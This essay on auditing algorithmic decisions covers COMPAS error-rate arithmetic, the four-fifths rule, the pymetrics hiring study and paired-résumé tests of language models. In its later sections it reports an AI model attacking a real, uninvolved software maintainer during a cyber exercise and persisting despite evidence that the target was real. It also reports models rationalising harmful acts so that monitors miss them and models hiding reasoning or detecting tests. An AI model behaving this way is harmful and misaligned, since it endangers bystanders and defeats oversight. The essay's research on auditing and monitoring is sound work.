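Chouldechova showed that this conflict follows from arithmetic. In a group of N people, the base rate p is the share who will reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value.

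The tool catches every reoffender except those it misses, so:

true positives = N × p × (1 − FNR)

If the PPV is 70%, every 70 correct flags come with 30 wrong ones. In general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive:

false positives = N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who will not reoffend, N × (1 − p). N cancels, which leaves:

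FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending is used on two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 70% of the people it flags will reoffend (a PPV of 0.7), and it misses 30% of those who will reoffend (an FNR of 0.3). In the first group, 500 people will reoffend. The tool flags 350 of them, along with 150 of the 500 who will not, so its false positive rate is 30%. In the second group, 300 will reoffend. The tool flags 210 of them, along with 90 of the 700 who will not, so its false positive rate is about 13%. A person who will not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate, even though the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups.

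The three measures can all be equal across groups only if the base rates are equal or the tool is perfect or useless. A tool that never flags anyone wrongly has a false positive rate of zero in every group, and so does one that never flags anybody. When base rates differ, any tool between these extremes must differ between groups on at least one measure, and its designers can only choose which.

Chouldechova calculates that, for COMPAS to bring the false positive rate for Black defendants down to the White rate while keeping the PPVs equal, it would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. Equalising both error rates means giving up predictive parity. In the example of the two groups, if the tool had a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 30% in both, its PPV would be 70% in one group and 50% in the other. A judge who treated flags in both groups alike would overestimate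 the risk in the second group. Chouldechova still thinks equalising the error rates may be the best choice in some cases, and notes that in the COMPAS data, allowing even a small difference in PPV would make it possible to adjust the error rates considerably.

Different base rates explain only part of the gap in Broward County. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and false negative rate for Black defendants as for White defendants, then by the identity, Black defendants' higher base rate would have produced a false positive rate of 38%. The actual rate was 45% because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than White ones, and its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants only partly offset this.

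The base rates are also too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building ProPublica's two-year data set left it with too large a share of reoffenders. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error rates hardly change, so ProPublica's central finding about them still holds, but the PPV falls because it depends on the base rate. With ProPublica's overall error rates of 32% and 37%, the identity gives a PPV of 61% at the original base rate and about 52% at the corrected one. A COMPAS flag was therefore probably a weaker sign of reoffending than the table suggests.

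### Does the gap show that COMPAS used race?

A system can produce unequal error rates without using group membership. For example, a tool might flag everyone with a previous arrest and nobody else. In both of two groups, 70% of people with a previous arrest will reoffend, as will 20% of those without one. The groups differ only in how many people have a previous arrest: 600 of 1,000 in Group A and 200 of 1,000 in Group B.

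| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 420 | 140 |
| Flagged, and will not | 180 | 60 |
| Not flagged, but will reoffend | 80 | 160 |
| Not flagged, and will not | 320 | 640 |
| False positive rate | 36% | 9% |
| False negative rate | 16% | 53% |

The pattern resembles the one in Broward County but is more extreme. Yet the tool applies one rule to everyone, so two people with the same record always get the same result. The error rates would be the same if the tool's designers had chosen the rule to disadvantage Group A.

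COMPAS uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Race is not one of them, according to ProPublica, but one asks whether a parent was ever in jail or prison. If Black defendants are more likely to answer yes, that question can raise their scores even though the tool never receives their race. Error rates don't show how much the answer affected the scores, and they can't settle the serious question of whether it is acceptable to hold a parent's imprisonment against someone.

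Researchers often try to isolate the effect of race by adjusting for other factors. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of previous offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.72, so differences in those factors explain part of the gap. The rest could come from race, from answers to risk-assessment questions that her adjustment left out, or from a factor such as age affecting the score in a way that her formula did not capture.

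Equal error rates don't show that a system ignores group membership, either. A county could equalize its false positive rates by flagging White defendants at a score of 5 and Black defendants only at a higher score. The rates would then be equal because the county used race. Some people would defend this and others would call it discrimination, but an auditor who saw only the equal rates wouldn't know that the county had set different thresholds.

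The Broward data on women show the same problem with predictive parity. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A high-risk rating therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. The system might have had to take sex into account for a high rating to correspond to the same reoffending rate in women and men.

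All these rates also depend on arrests, and many crimes don't lead to one. American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, according to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites. This matters most if police catch offenders from one group more often. Suppose that two groups each contain 1,000 people, of whom 400 reoffend, and that in each group a tool flags 280 of the reoffenders and 120 of the other 600 people. Its true false positive rate is 20% in both groups. If police arrest every reoffender in one group but only half of those in the other, whether or not the tool flagged them, the second group's records will show 260 false positives among 800 apparently law-abiding people, a rate of 32.5% that is higher only because of the policing. In other circumstances, uneven policing could hide a real gap.

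Unequal error rates matter even when they don't show why a system made its decisions, because they show who bears its mistakes. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone flagged the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups is then the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. If a flag added 12 months in custody, then at the Broward County rates, Black defendants who were not going to reoffend would spend on average about two and a half months longer in custody than their White counterparts. This disparity would be a reason to reconsider the policy even if COMPAS never used race in any form.

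### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Nobody can check errors this way in hiring, because employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have performed. Regulators therefore look at selection rates, using the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If an employer's test passes 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact.

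A low ratio can easily arise by chance when there are few applicants, so researchers and regulators also ask whether the difference is statistically significant. A common test divides the difference between two selection rates, s₁ and s₂, by the amount of variation that chance would be expected to produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(q(1 − q)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and q is their combined selection rate. A z of 1.96 or more counts as significant. With 400 White applicants and 40 Black applicants, selection rates of 60% and 45% give z = 1.84, just below that threshold. With 400 applicants in each group, the same rates give z = 4.2.

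The rule's legal future in the United States is uncertain. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency planned to act in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, but had not yet issued a final rule. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the Justice Department went further in June 2026, challenging the constitutionality of the EEOC's long-standing reading of the law on unintended discrimination. These changes affect the legal consequences of a low impact ratio, but not how it is calculated.

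### Four million job applications

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The data came from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers, and is one of the largest sets of automated hiring decisions that outside researchers have seen.

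Applicants to these positions played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Employers made the final decisions, but with an average of 2,404 applications per position, they were unlikely to look at people the model had not recommended.

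With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.525 / 0.583 = 0.90, well above 0.8. An earlier analysis by the company had also pooled the positions and found no problem.

American guidelines, however, assess discrimination job by job. When Bommasani and colleagues did the same, using positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, 17.6% of positions failed both the four-fifths rule and the significance test for Black applicants. Some of these failures could be due to chance, since hundreds of tests will produce some significant results even if no real differences exist. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter threshold designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among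 flagged positions to 5%. That left 82 of 772 positions, or 10.6%.

Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Adverse impact against Asian applicants appeared in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants.

The average hid these differences mainly because it spread them over applications to all positions. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that another 11,513 applications from Black applicants to the 82 positions would have been recommended at the rate of the most selected group. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to these positions, so the shortfall there was about 29 percentage points. Across all applications from Black applicants, the same shortfall is only 7.4 points.

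Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. In the researchers' example, a system that recommends only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses could have equal overall rates for men and women. Gaps in the same direction can nearly disappear if groups apply to jobs in different proportions. Suppose a system recommends 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants for one position, and 40% and 30% for another. The impact ratio is 0.75 for each position. If 900 of 1,000 Black applicants apply to the first position and the rest to the second, while White applicants divide equally between the two, the overall rates are 60% for White applicants and 57% for Black applicants, and the combined ratio is 0.95.

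Smaller groupings can still hide adverse impact. Among management jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, but five of the 34 positions showed adverse impact after correction. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors report results for each position. They note that official guidance on New York City's bias-audit law appears to allow vendors to merge data from many employers.

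The study is a limited measure of racial disparity. About 60% of the applicants did not report their race, and the researchers did not try to guess it. They think their figures are underestimates as a result, because the analysis left out positions with too few applicants whose race was known. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, so the study applies an American standard to some decisions that American law may not cover.

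Group rates also don't measure how often the same person is rejected. If four decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would be rejected for all of them. The actual figure was about 10%. Of people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. One reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so models that gave similar weight to the same traits tended to reject the same people. Some employers shared a model. Bommasani and colleagues also examined an earlier experiment in which researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. There, by contrast, the pattern of repeated rejection matched what independent decisions would produce.

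The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But people who applied only to positions like those they had actually chosen would need about 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. If these rejections fell equally on every racial group, no impact ratio would reveal them.

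### What a disparity justifies

The pymetrics models used game results rather than race as input, and the company tried to remove bias from each model before using it. In a study funded by pymetrics, external researchers had inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. The later disparities show that this precaution was not enough, but not why. Perhaps the applicants differed from the people the company had checked the models on, or perhaps some games measured habits that vary between groups and have little to do with the job.

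A disparity of this size justifies an investigation. Bommasani and colleagues note that under American law, evidence of adverse impact can be enough to open an investigation and can be used in court, but doesn't by itself show that an employer broke the law. They could not tell whether the models picked good employees, because they had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job. They also could not tell whether pymetrics could have built other models that served employers equally well with less adverse impact on Black applicants.

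The investigator should first check the comparison itself, including whether the groups are large enough, whether pooling has hidden or created a gap, and whether outcomes are recorded equally well for everyone. She should then ask the vendor what it trained the model to predict and what evidence links the model's inputs to the job. The choice of what to predict was the root of the disparity that Obermeyer and colleagues found in health care software. Finally, she should ask what alternatives the vendor tried, because a vendor that stopped at the first accurate model has a weak answer to a claim that an equally accurate and less harmful one was available.

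An employer that cannot explain why its screen rejects Black applicants at a far higher rate than others, or show that the screen predicts performance, has failed to justify using it, regardless of how the model reached its decisions. But an overseer who claims that the system rejected people because they were Black needs evidence about the features it used, which the impact ratio cannot provide.

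### What the comparisons leave out

Narayanan argues that comparing groups covers "too narrow a set of questions". He asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in it. Other objections would apply even if error rates were equal. Detaining people before trial because of what they might do does not punish a past crime, and some legal scholars object to it regardless of the defendant's race. Defendants may also be unable to understand or challenge their scores.

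In hiring, a company that chose applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1 for every group, given enough applicants, but would learn nothing about who could do the job. Narayanan suspects that some screening products are not much better than a lottery. One video interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. He complains that vendors advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, none has allowed an independent test of whether its product predicts job performance.

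Narayanan is right that a clean bias audit is weak evidence in a product's favour. The pymetrics study supports him, since even researchers with access to millions of decisions could not establish whether the models worked. But he goes too far in writing that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. At pymetrics, an applicant without a recommendation had little chance of being considered, so a gap in recommendations was very likely a gap in opportunities. Narayanan accepts that fairness measures can be diagnostics that alert people to discrimination in the wider system, but he objects to treating them as targets that a system only has to meet.

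His point about the wider system is stronger where officials have more freedom to depart from the output. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. According to research that Narayanan quotes, this happened because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed bail more in response to the scores than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges had been. An auditor could have compared the tool's error rates in every county without finding this, because the disparity arose after the tool had produced its scores.

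## Can testing from outside show which factors a system relies on?

A gap in selection rates doesn't show whether a screen used race or something correlated with it. An auditor can get closer to an answer by changing the inputs. If she resubmits a rejected application with only the name changed and the system now accepts it, the name made the difference. This test requires only black-box access. It also doesn't require knowing which applicants would have done the job well, so it avoids the lack of ground truth that weakens many error rates.

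### What a paired test measures

Resubmitting a case with one feature changed in this way is a paired test. Write f for the system, xᵢ for everything else in case i, and 1 and 0 for the two values of the feature. In that case the feature's effect is f(1, xᵢ) − f(0, xᵢ), and over n cases the test estimates the average:

average effect = (1/n) × Σ [f(1, xᵢ) − f(0, xᵢ)]

If the system answers yes or no, the tester counts yes as 1 and no as 0, and the average effect is the difference between the two rates of yes answers.

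When a system always gives the same output for the same input, a single case where changing one feature changes the decision proves that the feature can matter, because nothing else differed between the two submissions. Comparisons between groups can't prove this, since people who differ in race may differ in many other ways. Language models' answers can vary between tries, so testers must either switch off the randomness or repeat each version enough times to separate the effect from chance.

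A test that finds no effect is weaker evidence than one that finds an effect. By the rule of three, 300 pairs without a changed decision show at most that the feature changes fewer than 1% of decisions in similar cases. An average effect of zero is even weaker evidence, because opposite effects can cancel out. If a recent house move raises the fraud scores of 50 claimants by 10 points and lowers those of another 50 by 10 points, the average effect is zero even though every score changed. Testers should therefore also report how many pairs had different results.

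Even when changing a feature has a clear effect, the test does not show how the system uses that feature. One screening system might subtract a few points from every applicant with a certain postcode, while another uses postcodes only for applicants with short work histories, and the two could have the same average effect. The test also covers only the features that testers thought to change. Some changes also create unrealistic cases. A tester who raises an applicant's age from 30 to 60 but leaves a graduation date of 2018 is partly testing how the system handles an odd record.

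### Fourteen language models and 24,024 pairs of résumés

Economists tested employers this way long before they tested software. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment with 83,000 invented applications to large American companies found a smaller gap of 1.6 percentage points.

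Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, instructed fourteen language models to act as hiring managers and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should go forward to a phone interview. They built four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, making 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in their names. The researchers set the models to give the same answer every time and switched off hidden reasoning in OpenAI's newer models.

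The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.43. It treated both candidates alike in most pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the candidate with the White name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name, and (953 − 443) / 24,024 is 2.12%. If race made no difference, those 1,396 pairs should have split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the two counts, b and c, depart from an even split:

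χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although two of those results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. OpenAI's models favoured White names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, then showed no clear gap in March 2026. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested on gender favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points.

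Gao and colleagues think that developers' later training, meant to make models behave well, first overcorrected the bias and then moved towards neutrality. This explanation fits the figures, but an audit that changes only the candidates' names can't test a claim about training. The early end of the trend also depends on a single model. The audit does show that an employer can't assume one model's bias resembles another's, even when the same company made both.

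The averages also understate how often a name affected the decision. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, at 3.01 points, but it treated the two candidates differently in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. To produce that gap, it must have preferred the Black name in about 2,180 of those pairs and the White name in about 1,460. Some of these decisions may have depended on particular names rather than race, since a name can also suggest age or social class.

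An applicant's school, neighbourhood or past employers may also indicate her race, and the researchers deliberately kept these the same within each pair. A model that showed no gap between names could still reject Black applicants more often because of those other features. Gao and colleagues also used very simple instructions, and a commercial product built on the same model might use different ones.

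An employer can apply the same idea to its own applicants. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes resetting each applicant's sex, race and age to the values of the group that does best, rescoring the applicant, and flagging the decision if it changes. In a trial on census records, with high income standing in for a successful application, a reviewer who looked at the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest would have found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% if cases were chosen by group membership. The trial counted people as harmed if the decision changed under this same test, so it shows that the method ranks such cases well, but not how much other discrimination it misses. Barach acknowledges that the method misses influence through features it does not reset.

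### Influence through other features

Many systems never receive a person's race, so a tester has no race field to change. pymetrics' hiring models, for example, received only the results of games. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for such cases. It distinguishes direct influence, where a model uses a feature itself, from indirect influence, where the feature affects the output through related features. Its example is redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used zip codes, which largely reveal race in a segregated city.

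A common test of direct influence replaces a feature's values with random ones and measures how much accuracy falls. In the redlining example, randomizing race would have no effect. Randomizing zip code as well would also remove any other information it gives about a loan, while leaving intact any other features that carry information about race.

Adler and colleagues start from the idea that information about race has gone once nobody can predict race from the data that remain. They edit each of the other features as little as possible until it no longer gives race away, then run the unchanged model on the edited data:

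indirect influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the edited data

One way to edit a numerical feature such as income is to rank the people within each group and give those at the same relative rank the same value. If the person a quarter of the way up the ranking earns $20,000 in one group and $30,000 in the other, both get $25,000. The edited figures still show who earns more within each group, but no longer show which group anyone belongs to.

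An auditor can try the method on the invented tool that flags everyone with a previous arrest, which is 600 of the 1,000 people in Group A and 200 of the 1,000 in Group B. The tool is right about 1,520 of the 2,000 people, or 76%. To hide the groups, she gives both the same arrest rate, 40%, by deleting the arrests of 200 people in Group A and adding arrests for 200 in Group B, all chosen at random. The tool is then right about 1,320 people, or 66%. The drop of 10 percentage points is the indirect influence of group membership, which the tool never receives as an input.

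Accuracy fell because previous arrests help to predict reoffending within each group, and the auditor had falsified 400 of them. The test shows that the tool's accuracy depends on information tied to the group, but people can still disagree about whether that information is a fair basis for the decision. Like the tool's error rates, the drop in accuracy is not evidence of what the designers intended.

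Adler and colleagues' method also has practical limits. It edits one feature at a time, so a combination of edited features may still reveal race. The auditor also needs records of everyone's race and of the correct answers, so the usual problems with ground truth apply. Because the method measures influence by lost accuracy, it can miss edits that change many decisions but correct as many errors as they cause.

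### Changing one fact about a target

Testers can change the facts in the text a language model works from, much as they would change a field on a form. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this after an incident in its own tests. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the maintainer of a real software project who had no connection to the exercise. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

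In its written reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. This suggested that it attacked because it mistook a real person for a fictional one. If so, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in simulated replays with no internet access. On a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They gave the model the same edited summary and either let it continue its task or asked it directly about the target.

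After the model was given about four of the added facts, its answers more often than not described an attack as harmful and outside the scope of the exercise. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, so the mistaken belief cannot be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task, though they had no information about its training that could confirm this.

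When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Three attacks are still worrying, but the result shows that the model was not simply ignoring the summary. The instruction had a large effect, while facts about the victim had none.

Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test, so its restraint is weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because it recognised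 the simulations too often.

These results come from cybersecurity exercises, and models may behave more consistently when they sort job applications. But the study is a good reason to test models rather than rely on their answers about their own conduct. An employer can ask a screening model whether an applicant's name should matter, but needs to test it with paired résumés to find out whether the name affects its decisions.

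### Fitting a simple model to an opaque one

Paired tests become unwieldy when a system has hundreds of features, and developers often offer post hoc (after-the-fact) explanations of what drove a decision instead. These methods leave the opaque system unchanged and fit a simpler model to its outputs. One well-known method, LIME, explains one decision at a time. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs them through the system, and fits a linear formula to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The formula's weights are the explanation. Another method, SHAP, expresses the score as a sum of contributions from the features.

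A formula like this can mislead even in a very small example. Suppose a fraud screen gives every claim a score of 10, except that claimants who have both moved house and changed bank account get 70. To explain one claimant's 70, the software tries all four combinations of the two features and gives them equal weight. The linear formula that fits best is:

score = −5 + 30 (if moved) + 30 (if changed account)

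The claimant's score would have dropped by 60 points if she had not moved house, and moving adds nothing for someone who keeps the same account. But she would conclude from the formula that moving added 30 points. The formula also depends on which copies the software uses. If it uses only the original and the copies that differ from it in one feature, the formula becomes −50 + 60 + 60. This fits those three cases perfectly, but it doubles both weights and predicts a score of −50 for someone who neither moved nor changed accounts.

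Barach's method also uses a linear formula, to tell applicants which features counted against them. The explanation is faithful to that formula "by construction", as Barach says, but the formula did not make the decision. The flag on a decision is better evidence than the explanation attached to it, because the flag comes from running the real system twice.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) sets out the main criticisms of post-hoc explanation methods before answering them. Many popular methods give unstable explanations. Some widely used ones, including SHAP, can provably do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. For most models of any complexity, finding an explanation that is both simple and exactly faithful requires an impractical amount of computation. Evaluators also rarely have a correct explanation to compare with the result, so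 a bad one may go unnoticed.

Oh defends these methods by arguing that science has always used simplifications, and that an approximate explanation can suggest a hypothesis for researchers to test in the world. If a model's explanations point to an overlooked sign of a disease, a clinical study can find out whether the sign is real, even if the explanations describe the model only roughly. This argument is persuasive for science but of little help to an overseer, who needs to understand the model itself to find out why a screening system rejected someone. Oh distinguishes this from understanding the thing being modelled, and defends the methods mainly for that second purpose, with systems that are open to researchers.

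*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the bioethics journal Hastings Center Report, argues that even approximate explanations can help users understand how a system behaves, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify decisions they reach with the AI's advice. The first two claims have to be settled by experiment, and in the studies Buijsman reviewed, the usual kinds of explanation did little to improve people's decisions. The third is plausible, but it concerns the doctor's justification, not the model's reasons.

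Approximate explanations are more useful as leads. If one points to the claimant's house move, an auditor can resubmit her claim without the move and see the score fall from 70 to 10. The auditor can then try the same change on someone who kept her bank account. With two or three submissions, the auditor would be able to correct the mistake in the formula. An auditor without an explanation might have tried dozens of other features first.

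### A model's account of its own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Companies use other models to monitor this text for signs of misconduct. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. It may not be faithful, even though it looks like direct access to the model's reasons.

Paired tests can expose unfaithful reasoning. Suppose a screening model rejects a candidate, with her thin employment history as the stated reason, but accepts the same résumé under another name. Because the employment history was identical, it cannot explain the different decisions, and the stated reason was at best incomplete.

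Researchers run a similar test with hints, asking a model the same question with and without a clue to the answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the clue makes the model switch to B, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the clue. OpenAI lists reliance on a hint as one of the things a monitor might try to detect by reading a model's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, used tests that change the task in this way, among others. It found that monitors did better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions. The most advanced models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning typically made models easier to monitor.

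An influential explanation for such results is that models report their reasoning more faithfully when they need to write it down. AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?* describes 2023 experiments by Tamera Lanham and colleagues in which stated reasoning was more faithful in smaller models and on harder tasks. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases where the model needed the written steps and they still did not reveal what had influenced its answer, so an overseer cannot trust the reasoning just because the task is too hard for the model to do without it. The behaviours in that study were harmless, so the failure rates may differ for misconduct.

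The study acknowledges that its scoring method would give a perfect score to a model that listed every feature of a case as influential. Because a mention shows only that a feature appeared in the text, testing whether it affected the answer requires changing the input.

Reasoning can also mislead a monitor by making bad conduct look acceptable. In AISI's replays, the software project contained a file for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer must be an AI agent. A human programmer who used such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, all of which favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. They add that Anthropic's own monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in a similar incident there, because the stated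 reasoning appeared to excuse it.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's December 2026 report, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One of these properties is models' need to write out their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports AISI's figures for mathematics in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

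Another is that models used to have little control over what their reasoning showed. In earlier tests by OpenAI, 13 reasoning models followed instructions about the content of their reasoning at most 15.4% of the time, which the company took as a sign that they would also struggle to hide things from a monitor. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving out specified content when explicitly told to, though they have trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. It has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on training, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

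Outside auditors often see even less than these researchers did. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models only summaries of the reasoning. An auditor who relies on a summary can't be certain that either the summary or the written reasoning it describes matches the model's computation.

Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that models' reasoning became more informative when they were trained specifically for this, including in models whose reasoning had already become less informative. The paper does not establish whether the improvement would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

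## What does access to a model's internals add?

Testers who can only change a case and compare outputs have to guess which changes to try, and a model's written reasoning may leave out factors that affected its decision. An auditor with white-box access can examine the model's computation. In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, which only lets auditors send queries and see the outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading companies' models had mostly been limited to such access at the time. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs.

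Casper and colleagues reply that nobody can try every possible input, so black-box auditors can miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. These auditors also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks harmful answers, they cannot see what the model behind it would have produced. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to an input would most affect the output, instead of searching by trial and error.

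These are good reasons to think that more access makes more kinds of audit possible, but they don't show how much it improves an audit. Researchers have since tried to measure that.

### Access, data and computing power in three audits

Goyal and colleagues varied access to the model, the number of queries and computing power together. In place of a human auditor, they used a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit from whatever information it received. They increased access in steps, from the model's answer alone to all its hidden layers, adding the layer nearest the output first. They used the probe's size as a measure of computing power.

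One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, and the probe received between 4 and 100 queries and answers for each estimate. With moderately large probes, adding queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where the largest possible gap is 1. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

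Access to the internals added little because the gap between the groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor who can see outputs mainly needs more of them. If a model approves about half the people in each group, an auditor can estimate the gap to within about 20 percentage points by comparing 50 decisions from each group, and to within about 10 by comparing 200 from each. Inspecting the hidden layers for the 100 people in the smaller sample would reveal little about how the model treats everyone else.

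In another task, the probe had to detect a developer who reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had submitted. The researchers chose a substitute that closely resembled the original but led the model to the opposite answer with similar confidence. They scored the probe by AUROC, the measure called AUC in the chest X-ray studies. Here it counts the pairs of one manipulated and one honest response in which the detector gives the manipulated one the higher score:

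AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

For example, suppose a detector scores two manipulated responses at 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one manipulated and one honest response, the detector orders five correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks cases, so a detector with a perfect AUROC of 1 would still miss every manipulated response if someone set the cut-off too high.

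When the probe had access only to yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score raised this by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains brought the average AUROC to about 0.69, including results from the smallest probes and data sets. Many different inputs can produce the same "yes", but the first hidden layer is computed directly from the input, so it plausibly keeps traces of which input the model actually received. A developer could try to forge the activations as well, but Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing one answer.

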